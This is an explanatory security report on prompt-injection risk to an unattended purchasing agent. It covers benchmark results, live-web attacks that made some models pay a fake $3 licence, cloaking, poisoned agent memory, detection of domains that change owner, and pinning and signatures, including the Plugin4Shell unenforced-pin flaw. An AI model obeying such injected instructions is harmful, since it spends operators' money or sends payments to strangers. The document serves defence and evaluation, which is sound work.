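All the coding rows are for models that reason before answering. "Off" means without Anthropic's probes, which check fetched material for injected instructions before the model acts on it. Anthropic's ordinary filters for dangerous requests stayed on, and they redirected 23 percent of Fable 5.1's runs on the mixed tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. The attacks succeeded about equally often against both models.

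Anthropic's models rank differently on the two tests. Fable 5.1 resisted the fixed attacks much better than Opus 5, but Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 more than three times as often as against Opus 5. An operator who relied on only one score could choose the wrong model. The probes cut Shade's success against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios.

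The success rate also depends on the kind of task. Within 15 attempts, the fixed attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1 percent of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3 percent when it was coding and 0.0 percent when it called tools. A purchasing agent that receives pages as text and places orders through a tool is most like the tool-calling case. If it clicks through the supplier's shop as a person would, it is closer to the screen-based case.

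Between 24 and 53 percent of the fixed attacks succeeded within 15 attempts against most models from other companies. Gray Swan ran the benchmark, but Anthropic chose which results to publish. Anthropic left out models that contestants had targeted directly, because attacks tailored to those models would have made them look worse by comparison.

Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up and every extra attempt increases the chance that someone notices. Most strangers who buy an expired domain do lack that knowledge. But extra attempts are less likely to be noticed when the agent is unattended, since it returns to the source without any effort from the attacker and may record the failed attempts in a transcript that nobody opens.

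*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored 97.13 percent against attacks in outside content and 99.99 percent against direct attacks. Its failure rate for indirect attacks was therefore 2.87 percent, nearly 300 times the direct rate. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap in an earlier model. A single percentage can't be compared with Anthropic's results without knowing the number of attempts, the attacker's ability to adapt and the safeguards in use. VentureBeat compared safety documents published up to late May and found that OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 only on connectors, its links to outside services, and only against known attacks. It also found that Google had published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

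PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The company reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, and believes no other benchmark has recorded a successful attack on that model. PromptArmor works in AI security and benefits from such findings, but they are a useful check on developers' tests of their own products.

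### How quickly a score goes out of date

When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts. The later Fable 5.1 card lists 4.8 percent for the same model. The published comparison had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks by then, which probably explains most of the increase. According to the card, browser attacks developed against the older Opus 4.7 still succeed against more recent models when the additional safeguards are off.

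Even so, models have improved a great deal. In February, VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen. In an earlier Anthropic test, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each browser scenario. Against Opus 4.5, 8.0 percent of its attacks succeeded without safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved safeguards.

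Newer models have been released since those in the table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes, but has a reservation about malicious instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the card for Anthropic's next Fable model, which has its own section on injection. An operator should check the current model's results, and do so again after each upgrade.

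### From one read to a year of reads

Let *p* be the chance that an agent obeys an injected instruction on one read. If the result of one read doesn't affect the chance on another, the agent resists on all *n* reads with probability (1 − *p*)^*n* and obeys at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table uses Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate of 0.1 percent and a source that carries an attack on every visit.

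| Period | Reads, at one every four hours | Chance that the agent obeys at least once |
|---|---|---|
| A weekend | 15 | 1.5% |
| 30 days | 180 | 16.5% |
| A year | 2,190 | 88.8% |

To keep the risk over a year below 5 percent, *p* would have to be about one in 43,000. No test with a few thousand attacks can confirm a rate that low. Using the card's raw counts instead of the rounded rate would reduce the risk over a year to about 79 percent, because five successes in 7,124 runs is 0.07 percent.

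Older results suggest that assuming attempts are independent exaggerates the risk. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38 percent in ten attempts and 99 percent in 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6 and 63 percent. For Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, the same assumption predicts near certainty well before the 200th attempt, but the measured rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

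Some scenarios remain hard for attackers, such as the nine in which Shade never succeeded against Fable 5.1. An average rate combines agents that would fail in the first week with others that would resist all year, and an operator doesn't know which kind they have. Rereading an unchanged page also exposes an agent to less variety than a series of different attacks would. A model that resists the text once will probably resist it again, though its answers vary somewhat from run to run.

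A new owner could instead raise the risk by revising the text after each failure, so *p* might rise during the year. The owner might see from the website's records that the agent had returned, and would know from an order or email that it had obeyed. The 88.8 percent figure shows that a single-attempt score offers little reassurance when an agent makes thousands of visits, but because *p* can change, it is not a forecast for any particular agent.

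### Attacks on the live web

Researchers have also found injected instructions on real websites. Earlier examples were mostly mild, such as applicants' hidden requests in CVs, or notices meant to stop AI systems from copying a site. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes more serious cases. Some pages contained instructions meant to trigger payments, destroy data or extract confidential information, and another promoted a phishing site that imitated a betting company. Unit 42 identified 22 techniques for building and hiding such instructions.

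Unit 42 graded attacks by what the attackers were trying to do, because it could see little of what happened afterwards. One page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments, and contained hidden text meant to make an automated reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 believed this was the first reported attack of its kind on a real site, but knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad checker.

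Some instructions to agents are benign. In a note at the start of its article, Unit 42 asks AI agents to treat the examples as educational and not to follow them. A safeguard that blocked every page with text addressed to agents would also block this article.

Zscaler tested models on live attacks from two campaigns that had pushed their sites up the search rankings, Mascellino reports. One site posed as the documentation for a Python library and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. Zscaler sent its own agent to the sites with 26 different models, and four of the models made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. A charge that small could easily fall below an operator's spending limit.

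The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged it legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real DeBank, but no model did when Zscaler provided the genuine site for comparison. That defence works against an imitator at a different address. It may fail when a stranger registers a supplier's expired domain, because the genuine site is gone and the address in the operator's records now leads to the stranger's site.

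Neither Zscaler's test nor AIR's search benchmark provides a rate of successful attacks on agents in real use. Zscaler's agent made its four payments in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, so they show that the text can make an agent pay but not that anyone lost money to it. AIR's benchmark measured how often searches returned malicious content, but not how often an agent obeyed it.

### Pages that look different to people and agents

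A web server can send different pages to different visitors. Each request includes information such as the visitor's network address and the type of program being used, which many sites use legitimately to send a smaller page to a phone or a French page to a reader in France. Using this information to deceive visitors is called cloaking. A hostile owner might show the supplier's familiar page to everyone except automated visitors, and send those a different price or an injected instruction. Sable Squirrel's football sites already did much the same to infected computers.

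Cloaking is harder to detect than hidden text. In the campaigns that Zscaler found, the instructions weren't visible on the screen, but a person could find them in the page's code. A cloaked site can send a person's browser a page whose code doesn't contain the instructions at all.

The most natural check, opening the page in a browser, shows only what the site sends to that browser. Suppose the purchasing manager notices a strange order, opens the supplier's page and sees a normal price. The manager concludes that the agent misread the price and lets the agent carry on, but the site may have sent the agent different text. Visiting the page again from the agent's own machine would be a better check, but the site could have changed the page by then. To find out what caused the order, the manager needs the full text that the agent received during that run, not a summary.

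### Instructions that outlast the visit

A hostile instruction in a Moltbook agent's task list could have remained there after the page it came from was gone. Many agents also keep notes between runs, such as which products they follow or what they ordered last week, and a hostile instruction could persist in those notes in the same way.

Suppose a stranger controls the purchasing agent's news feed for one afternoon and gets the agent to note the stranger's bank account as the steel supplier's new one. The publisher recovers the feed that evening. The next morning, the agent loads its notes, reads four clean sources, and pays a genuine invoice into the stranger's account, so checking that day's sources would not reveal why the payment went there.

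The note may also no longer show where its text came from. The model first received the text in a fetched page, which has the lowest rank, but now receives it among the agent's own notes, perhaps next to the operator's instructions. Unless the agent recorded the source, the model can't distinguish a stranger's sentence from its own conclusions. A saved link can do similar damage, as it did when Ash kept the address of a constitution that someone else could edit.

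An attacker can use an agent's memory to split an attack into steps that look harmless. For example, purchasing agents routinely save suppliers' bank details and pay invoices using the details on file. Anthropic's products can check both incoming material and outgoing actions, but checking each step separately may miss the connection between them.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) includes poisoned memory among four kinds of attack that separate research teams published within about ten days in July. The injection rates in the table don't measure how long an instruction survives in memory. A successful injection affects only one run unless the agent keeps notes, in which case it can affect every later run until someone deletes the entry, even if the compromised source has been blocked.

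### A source that used to be trustworthy

None of these tests isolated the effect of earlier trust. To do that, researchers would have to give the same agent the same injected text from two sources, one it had read without trouble for months and one it had never seen. Zscaler's comparison of a fake DeBank site with the real one comes closest, but the fake site had never been trustworthy.

The result would probably depend on what the agent remembers. An agent that starts each run afresh has no record of reading a page 500 times before. Only the operator's prompt distinguishes that page from any other, and a prompt that calls it the official source of prices could make a model more likely to accept whatever appears there. An agent that keeps notes might have recorded that the page is reliable, which could have the same effect. But if it had also recorded last month's prices and the supplier's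 usual terms, it could compare them with the new owner's text.

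## How to tell that the owner has changed

An agent that detects a new owner by comparing a price on the page with last month's has already read the new owner's text. Operators would rather find out earlier, from evidence outside the page. Several records can show that a source has changed hands, but no public signal proves that it hasn't, so a clean result means only that the checks found none of the changes they can detect.

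Each signal misses some kinds of change, and most also raise false alarms. False alarms matter because changes of control are rare and somebody has to investigate every alarm.

### The creation date

The most useful check compares the date the operator decided to trust a source with the domain's creation date. The operator records the first date, and software regularly looks up the second through RDAP or WHOIS. If the creation date is later, the registration the operator trusted has ended and somebody has registered the name again.

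Suppose the furniture maker approved the steel supplier's page on 10 June 2024, when the record showed a creation date in 2009. The supplier's registration runs out in March 2027, the registry deletes it, and a stranger registers the name on 5 May. The creation date is now 5 May 2027, so the rule raises an alarm. If the lookup is done before each run, the alarm comes before the agent reads anything from the stranger. The rule doesn't depend on the page's content, so it raises the alarm even if the stranger puts up an exact copy of the old page.

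The rule rarely raises a false alarm. It would if the supplier let its domain expire and then registered it again, which Muzammil and colleagues consider uncommon. If the operator decides to trust the new holder, it has to record a new trust date and keep checking, because the domain may change hands again. More than 210,000 of the domains that EchoLoc found had been re-registered at least twice, and one had been re-registered 21 times.

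Missed changes of owner are more serious. In *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026) used creation dates to study what happens when other systems keep treating a domain name as valid after its owner has gone. They concede that their method detects new registrations, not new owners. The creation date stays the same when a domain is sold, auctioned before deletion or broken into, or when someone takes over a released cloud service.

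A change in the holder's name would reveal many sales, but few registration records have shown the name since the European Union's data protection law took effect. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues therefore call it impractical to detect new holders this way.

Some country registries don't supply the date either. Responses for Germany's .de domains leave it out, and Estonia's .ee has no RDAP server. Other servers limit the number of queries, so some lookups fail. The furniture maker's software should report "unknown" when it can't get the date, because treating that as a pass would make every .de supplier always look safe.

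### Checking once or every time

An entry on an allowlist usually records a single decision. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues measured how such one-time decisions age in two other systems.

Maven Central is a public store of Java software. A publisher can claim a section of it by proving control of a domain, and the store doesn't check again. By spring 2026, the domain registrations behind 4,842 of its 31,853 sections (15.2 percent) had ended, half of them more than three and a half years earlier. The Ethereum Name Service links domain names to cryptocurrency wallets. Its older method also checks only once, and about 24 percent of the links made that way were still in place after the domain's registration had ended. Its newer method repeats the check whenever someone uses a link, so an outdated link works only while computers keep a temporary copy of the old answer, typically for a few minutes.

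In 214 of Maven Central's sections, new software appeared after someone had re-registered the section's domain. These were not necessarily attacks, because the researchers could not tell whether the old owner, the new one or somebody else had published the software. But programs that automatically install the latest version would have accepted it whoever published it.

Domain registrations tend to lapse just after an anniversary, most often the first. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating repeat checks at those times. That makes sense for a store with tens of thousands of names, but the purchasing agent has only one supplier's page to look up. It might as well check on every run, since a yearly check could leave it reading a stranger's prices for months.

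### Expiry dates and PyPI's checks

A domain's creation date changes only once a new holder has taken over. Expiry and status fields can give a warning while the old holder still has the name, but PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) explains that no field directly shows that a domain has expired, so a checker has to infer it from other details.

PyPI needed a warning when its users' email domains expired, because a stranger who registered an expired domain could receive the password-reset emails sent there. At least one PyPI project was taken over this way, in 2022. Accounts active since the start of 2024 also require a second proof of identity, but for accounts last active before then, access to the email address alone could be enough.

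PyPI uses Domainr, a domain status service, to check each of its users' email domains, and removes an address's verified status when its domain enters redemption. By 18 August 2025, about 1,800 addresses had lost that status, about 1,500 of them in the first batch in June. The rest averaged roughly four a day.

PyPI describes its checks as daily but also mentions an interval of 30 days. A daily job probably works through the list and checks each domain about once a month. Monthly checks would be just frequent enough for ordinary generic domains, because a 30-day redemption period can't fall entirely between two checks. They would not be frequent enough for country domains with a shorter recovery period, and a name auctioned before deletion never enters redemption.

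The alarm is false when the holder pays late and keeps the domain. PyPI's post doesn't report how many such cases there were, but in the Dutch registry's test fewer than one in a hundred owners recovered a domain, even after a warning. A false alarm also does little harm here, because the user can verify the address again.

PyPI doesn't try to detect a domain that changes hands without expiring. It assumes that the buyer and seller are cooperating in a legitimate transfer, which is reasonable for a user's account. The assumption is less safe for the furniture maker, which takes no part in the sale of its supplier's domain, because a buyer who is honest with the seller may still treat the seller's customers badly.

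### Name servers and mail records

A domain's name server records show which company's servers answer DNS queries for it, and its mail records show where its email goes. A new holder usually sets up both again, so an operator can watch for a change by looking them up each day and saving the results. Security companies do this on a much larger scale by collecting DNS responses from many networks, a practice known as passive DNS. *DomainLynx* (2024) describes a system that finds deceptive lookalike domains and uses passive DNS partly to spot suspicious changes in where a domain points.

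A domain's DNS records can reveal a sale that its creation date doesn't, for example when a buyer moves a supplier's site to their own hosting provider. A new mail record is especially worth checking if the agent emails orders to that domain, because a stranger would need a working mail server to read them.

Neither record changes if a buyer keeps the old providers, and an intruder can edit the website without changing either one. When someone exploits a dangling DNS record, the supplier's own entry also stays the same. After a "Sitting Ducks" attack, the list of name servers can look normal even though the servers now give different answers.

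An honest company causes a false alarm whenever it changes its web host or moves its email to Google or Microsoft. A small supplier might do this every few years, but an operator with a thousand suppliers would see it regularly.

A long absence from the registry's public list of working names is stronger evidence of a new owner than a change of provider. Where Thottungal Valapu and colleagues had no creation date, they treated a domain as having ended if it was missing from that list for 80 days or more. They set the threshold high because they preferred missing a change to reporting a false one. An operator would want a lower threshold, since the supplier's .com domain might be missing for only about 43 days before a stranger took the name. A gap of that length could still have an innocent cause, such as an unnoticed technical fault, but it justifies phoning the supplier.

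### Certificates

A website with a secure address needs a certificate, a signed file that links the domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority issues it after the applicant shows control of the domain, for example by placing a code in its DNS records. Certificates from publicly trusted authorities appear in public logs. *DarkDNS* (2024), a study of newly registered domains, notes that researchers can follow these logs freely, whereas passive DNS feeds are commercial.

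Most new owners of a domain need a new certificate because the old owner keeps the private key to the old one. A new entry will therefore appear in the certificate transparency logs after most domain expiries and many sales. A stranger who takes over a released cloud service can usually get a certificate for the address that still points to it, so the logs are one of the few outside signs of a dangling DNS record.

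The entry for a new owner's certificate looks much like a routine renewal, and renewals are becoming more frequent. Certificates from Let's Encrypt, a free authority, last 90 days, so a site that uses them gets at least four a year. Let's Encrypt plans to shorten them to 45 days by 2027, and industry rules will limit all public certificates to 47 days by 2029, when every site will need about eight a year. Let's Encrypt already offers six-day certificates, which would mean about 60 a year.

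Shorter lifetimes are still a good idea, because old certificates are dangerous. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues studied newly created domains and found 675,000 certificates that were still valid after the registration ended. These typically stayed valid for another 75 days, and only 4.3 percent were ever revoked. About 7,300 were still in use on the old server after someone else had registered the name, so the former owner could have impersonated the new one to any visitor it managed to divert. But each reduction in lifetime adds routine entries to the log, which makes any single entry weaker evidence of a new owner.

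The certificate seldom identifies its holder. *ROI* (2022), which describes a method for identifying the organisations that receive personal data, explains that authorities issue the most common type without checking who the applicant is. That type makes up 95 percent of log entries, according to Thottungal Valapu and colleagues. The more expensive type includes an organisation's name, which the authority has checked. If the steel supplier has a certificate of this type and the next one names a different company, the operator has good reason to ask whether the owner has changed.

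An unchanged certificate doesn't rule out a change of control either, because an intruder on the supplier's server can use the existing one. *DarkDNS* points out that certificate authorities don't always recheck a domain before issuing another certificate, so a domain may no longer exist even though its certificate is less than 398 days old.

### A change of subject or language

Many new owners don't try to imitate the old one. Muzammil and colleagues describe a golf club's domain, first registered in 1998, that now offers an unofficial gambling app with jackpots in Indonesian rupiah. A site about books on clothing became a guide to football betting in Vietnam. The malicious sites that EchoLoc found often had titles in Vietnamese, Indonesian or Russian. A program that compared each page's language and subject with those of a saved copy would have detected all of these changes.

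A program that checks for a change of owner should also record the final address after any redirects. A former programming tutorial blog now redirects visitors to an adult site, and the destination changes between visits.

Comparing a source's current text with its earlier text works however control changed hands, including through a break-in, as long as the new controller changes the text noticeably. It fails if they copy the old text and lower one price. It can also fail against cloaking, which shows different text to different visitors, unless the comparison uses the text the agent received.

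The check could raise a false alarm when a supplier redesigns its site, adds an English version or starts selling aluminium. EchoLoc's tests give some idea of the difficulty, although they measured whether a page was malicious, not whether it had changed. Using only GPT-4o's assessment, the classifier caught 97 percent of the malicious pages, but 16 percent of the pages it flagged were harmless. Using only the page's code and a screenshot, it caught 83 percent, and 3 percent of the pages it flagged were harmless. EchoLoc combined the two to get a better balance between missed pages and false alarms.

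Those results came from a collection in which 26 percent of the pages were malicious. The share would be far smaller among an operator's ordinary suppliers, so a much larger proportion of the flags would be false even if the classifier performed just as well on each kind of page.

### What each signal can detect

In this table, "sale" includes auctions before deletion.

| Signal | Expiry and deletion | Sale | Dangling DNS | Break-in | False alarms |
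|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation date later than trust date | Yes, if the registry publishes the date | No | No | No | Rare |
| Expiry date and status | Often, before the change | Sometimes before an auction, otherwise no | No | No | When the owner renews late |
| Name servers and mail records | Usually | Often, unless the buyer keeps the same providers | No | Only if the intruder redirects the domain or its mail | When the owner changes provider |
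| New certificate | Usually | Often | Usually | Rarely | At every renewal |
| Subject or language | If the new owner doesn't imitate the old one | Same | Same | If the intruder changes the text noticeably | When the owner rewrites the site |

The signs in the table are least reliable for dangling DNS. Only the certificate logs and the text itself are likely to reveal this kind of takeover, and in the logs it will appear among many harmless entries. A competent break-in may leave none of the signs in the table.

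### A thousand sources

An invented example shows how much the false alarms matter. An operator monitors 1,000 sources, each of which gets four new certificates a year. In one year, 10 of the sources change hands, 6 through expiry and deletion and 4 in other ways.

| | Alarm on every new certificate | Alarm when the creation date is later than the trust date |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms in a year | 4,000 | 6 |
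| True alarms | 10 | 6 |
| False alarms | 3,990 | 0 |
| Changes missed | 0 | 4 |

The example overstates how well the certificate alarm works, because it assumes that every change of control produces one of the 4,000 certificates, and most break-ins would not. Even so, only one alarm in 400 is true. If each takes ten minutes to investigate, the operator spends 667 hours a year on them, or about four months of full-time work. Long before finishing, whoever has the job will probably start dismissing alarms unread, including the ten real ones. Once certificates last no more than 47 days, the operator will get about 8,000 alarms a year, and only one in 800 will be true.

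The creation-date rule takes about an hour a year to apply. It makes generous assumptions of its own, that every registry publishes the date and that no owner re-registers a name it had lost. If two of the six expired names ended in .de, the rule would catch four changes and miss six.

If the operator uses both alarms, the creation-date rule finds six of the ten changes of owner, but the operator would still have to check 3,994 certificates to find the other four, or about one in a thousand. The operator would do better to check the certificate log only for sources that already look suspicious for another reason, such as a page that vanished for a month.

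The rule's advantage also depends on the invented split between changes of control through expiry and all others. If most changes were sales, the rule would miss most of them. The real split can't be determined from the public records, because a sale often leaves no trace in them.

### Account numbers

Accounts sometimes have a better signal, because many services give each one a permanent number as well as a name, such as Google's "sub" identifier. GitHub numbers both accounts and repositories, and the numbers stay the same when the owner changes the name.

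In *Malicious Or Not*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found 121 skills exposed to takeover through released GitHub usernames. GitHub blocks the reuse of a repository's name once enough people have downloaded the repository. The researchers registered the released usernames and entered the old repository names to see which ones GitHub still allowed, but didn't create the repositories. They kept the usernames so that nobody else could take them. They had to register each account by hand and tested only repositories with at least five stars, so the count of 121 excludes skills in less popular repositories.

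An operator could detect the takeover of a skill's GitHub link by saving the numeric IDs of the account and repository when it installs the skill, then comparing them with the current ones. If the author only changes their username, GitHub forwards the old link and the IDs still match. If a stranger then takes the old username and creates a repository with the old name, the link still works, but the IDs no longer match. The operator does not have to judge whether the new content looks harmless.

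The operator needs both the repository's number and the account's number, because a repository keeps its number when it passes to another account. False alarms should be rare, though an author who moves a project to a company account would cause one. Neither number identifies the person using the account, so neither changes if a thief steals the author's password, or if the author sells the account or lets someone else publish through it.

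The furniture maker can do something similar with its instruction document. As the owner, it can save the list of accounts that may edit the document and check the current list against the saved one before each run. This would reveal a newly invited editor but not a stranger who had signed in as the consultant.

Holzbauer and colleagues recommended that marketplaces store and distribute the skills themselves, as ClawHub does, so that the files a user receives no longer depend on who holds a released username.

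### Asking the mail server

An agent can't look up who holds a mailbox, but there is a standard way to have the receiving mail server check whether the holder has changed. *The Require-Recipient-Valid-Since Header Field and SMTP Service Extension* (RFC 7293; Mills and Kucherawy, 2014) lets a sender attach to a message the date when it last knew that the mailbox belonged to the intended recipient. If the current holder got the mailbox after that date, the server refuses the message and can return a code meaning "Mailbox owner has changed".

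Suppose a salesperson at the steel supplier uses a free email account and confirmed the address to the furniture maker in June 2024. In 2026, the provider gives the address to somebody else. An order carrying the June 2024 date would bounce instead of reaching the new holder. A suspension of the account would not count as a change, provided nobody else received its mail.

The server can answer yes, no or unknown, and servers may handle "unknown" differently. That answer is likely after a domain changes hands, because the new owner may not have the old owner's records of who had which mailbox. A dishonest new owner also controls the server and can set it to accept everything. Mills and Kucherawy acknowledge that the date is "nothing more than a request". The standard therefore helps when an honest provider reassigns an address, but hardly at all when a stranger takes over a whole domain.

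The check has two further limits for the purchasing agent. Servers ignore the date for shared addresses such as sales or postmaster, which are the kind a supplier publishes. The check also covers only messages that the agent sends, so the agent can't use it to tell who wrote the invoice in its inbox.

Few mail systems seem to support the standard. It grew out of Yahoo's decision to reissue inactive addresses, and by October 2014 Facebook was using it for mail to Yahoo users, according to The Register's *Yahoo! Timestamps! Now! Block! Facebook! Email! Snoops!* (2014). But Mozilla's *Support Require-Recipient-Valid-Since e-mail header*, a request to add it to the bug-tracking program Bugzilla, was still open 12 years later with nobody assigned to it. As late as October 2023, a developer asked users of the mail server Exim whether they would want it (Galaganov 2023, *Request for feedback on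 Require-Recipient-Valid-Since (RFC 7293)*).

The standard has not been withdrawn, and a draft by Melnikov (2025) proposes listing it as optional for programs that submit mail. But another draft from the IETF, the body that publishes email's technical standards, leaves it out of a short list of extensions that mail systems must or should support. Together these suggest that support for the standard is limited, though neither is a count of the servers that support it.

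Low uptake also makes the strict form of the check hard to use. By default, a mail server that supports the standard must return the message if the next server on the route does not support it. An agent that required the check for every order would probably have most of its orders returned, including those to suppliers whose address had never changed hands.

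## Tying trust to a key or a fixed copy instead of an address

The checks so far try to detect whether an address has a new owner. An operator can rely less on them by having the agent's software accept text only if it matches a reviewed copy or carries proof of who wrote it. A stranger who takes over the address can still publish there, but the software discards the text before the model reads it.

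### Pinning the instruction document

Pinning relies on a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. In skills.sh's *agent-supply-chain* (2026), a skill for protecting agents' plugins and tools, a program hashes every file and saves the hashes in a list. Later it hashes the files again and reports any difference from the list as tampering.

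Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing manager reviews the instruction document on 1 March and saves its hash and a copy of the text. Before each run, ordinary software fetches the document, hashes it and compares the result with the saved hash. The software passes the text to the model only if the hashes match; otherwise, it withholds the new version and alerts the manager. If a stranger signs in as the consultant on 10 March and changes the choice of supplier, the change does not reach the agent.

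The saved hash has to be kept where neither the consultant's account nor the agent can change it. Otherwise an intruder could approve their own edit, or use an injected instruction to get the agent to approve it.

Honest edits have to wait for approval too. If the manager and the consultant change the document twice a month, there are 24 approvals a year, which is little work to protect 2,190 runs. The operator must also decide what happens after a mismatch. Using the saved copy keeps the agent working, but on old instructions, so it might order from a supplier that the manager removed that morning. Cancelling the run avoids this, but lets anyone who can edit the document stop the agent.

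A pin protects only the text it covers. If the instruction document sends the agent to another page for the list of approved suppliers, that page needs its own pin. Pinning AIR's brand-landingpage skill would not have helped its users, because AIR changed only the page that the skill linked to.

Pinning is poorly suited to the supplier's price page because the agent reads the page to learn what has changed. A hash can show that the page is different but not how, so a one-cent price cut, a stock counter or today's date would cause the same mismatch as an injected instruction. If the manager had to approve every new version, they would be checking the prices themselves, leaving the agent little to do.

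The news feed has the same problem, since the agent needs the new items. Software could save a hash of each old item to detect whether a new owner rewrites one, but the owner could put the same text in a new item instead.

### Plugin4Shell

Coding agents already use pinning for plugins, which are add-ons that can include skills and scripts. Red Hat (2026) warns that without pinning, users who install a Claude Code plugin get whatever its repository contains at that moment, so one malicious change reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards. A marketplace can guard against this by listing the hash of one exact version, which the agent is then supposed to install.

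On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed that four widely used coding agents did not enforce these pins. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, which gave the flaw its name, explains that the agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could make the agents install different code while the pin still appeared to work.

According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), that person could be an author who had turned malicious, someone who had stolen a maintainer's account or a new owner of the repository. They could replace a harmless plugin even if the marketplace was honest and its review thorough. Trent (2026) points out in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex also updated plugins automatically by default, so the replacement could be installed without any action by the user.

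The fix is for the agent to check which version of the code it fetched and stop unless that version matches the pin. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a one-line fix. AIR argues that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem because the comparison has to happen inside the agent.

| Agent | Vendor's response |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
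| OpenAI's Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR checked on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot, owned by Microsoft | No fix found by late September |
| Google's Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google was retiring the program for most users |

Digital Matters found that Anthropic's release notes didn't mention the repair, so a user who read them would not have known the update was urgent. OpenAI included the new check in its list of changes. As of 18 September, none of the four companies had published a security advisory.

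AIR sells a plugin marketplace and filter, and used the disclosure to announce that its customers were unaffected. Its figure of "millions" of vulnerable agents is an estimate of how many were exposed, not how many were attacked. OpenAI publicly added the missing comparison, so AIR's account isn't the only evidence of the flaw.

The figure of 925 from AIR's earlier work on "SkillJacking" is a count of skills, and AIR puts the number of affected agents at 134,000. A pin recorded before such a takeover would protect an agent from the new owner's code if the agent checked the pin.

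Even a pin that works correctly doesn't identify the author, and anyone who pins a malicious version will keep getting that version. *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026), a webinar notice from The Hacker News, reports that attackers disguised malicious changes by exploiting gaps in pinning on GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for programmers.

### What a signature adds

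A digital signature can protect text that the operator has never seen. The publisher creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and gives out the public one. The publisher uses the private key to calculate a signature from a text, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text.

Suppose the steel supplier signs every price list, and the furniture maker saved the supplier's public key when it approved the page in June 2024. The agent's software can then accept new prices every day without a person reviewing them. A stranger who registers the lapsed domain in 2027 can copy the old page, but can't sign a changed price.

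The key must not depend on the domain. A website's certificate doesn't meet this condition, because the domain's new owner can get a valid one. If the agent downloaded the signing key from the supplier's site on each run, the new owner could replace the key too.

*HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) defines a standard way to sign web traffic. It was designed for messages that cross several connections, not for addresses that change hands. Encryption normally protects a single connection, but a request or a page may travel over several, for example when a company's gateway decrypts traffic and passes it on. The standard lets the recipient check selected parts of a message even if intermediaries have added or reordered other parts.

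The sender puts a hash of the page's text in a field called Content-Digest and signs that field rather than the text itself. The recipient therefore has to check the signature, then hash the page it received and compare the result with that field. Skipping the second step would repeat the mistake behind Plugin4Shell, because a genuine signature could accompany somebody else's text.

Backman and colleagues let each application decide where the recipient gets the public key. One option they mention is registering the key in advance, as the furniture maker did in this example. They describe their standard as a toolkit that is "not sufficient in creating an overall security story".

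A genuine signature can also be out of date. The stranger could save a price list that the supplier signed when prices were low and republish it a year later. The standard allows a signature to carry a creation time and an expiry time, but the agent's software has to require them.

### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) deals with old signatures and stolen keys more thoroughly. Its development began in 2009 and drew on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular programs for installing software on Linux. TUF protects software updates but can handle any kind of file, including a price list.

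TUF divides the work of signing among four roles, each with its own keys.

| Role | What it signs | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that each role may use | A stranger introducing their own keys |
| Targets | The hash and size of each approved file | Altered or substituted files |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every list of approved files | A mixture of lists that were never current together |
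| Timestamp | A regularly renewed statement of the latest snapshot's hash | Old files passed off as current |

The separation limits what a thief can do with one key. The timestamp key has to be on a connected computer because a program uses it automatically, so it is the easiest to steal, but a thief can't use it to approve a new file. TUF recommends keeping the keys for the other three roles offline. A role can also require signatures from several keys, such as any two of three, so that one stolen key is not enough to sign for that role.

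Every signed list has an expiry date, and the software rejects any version older than the last one it accepted. Suppose the supplier's price lists were valid for a week. A stranger who waited for its .com domain to expire and be deleted could not reuse the last list, because the list would expire while the page was offline. If the domain were sold and the page stayed online, the new owner could republish the last list for up to a week. After that, the software would reject the list as expired and report a problem, so the operator would not assume that the supplier had simply kept its prices the same.

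A small steel supplier is unlikely to run all of this for one customer. Signing a dated price list with a single offline key would provide part of the protection, although stealing that one key would defeat it.

### Signed skills in 2026

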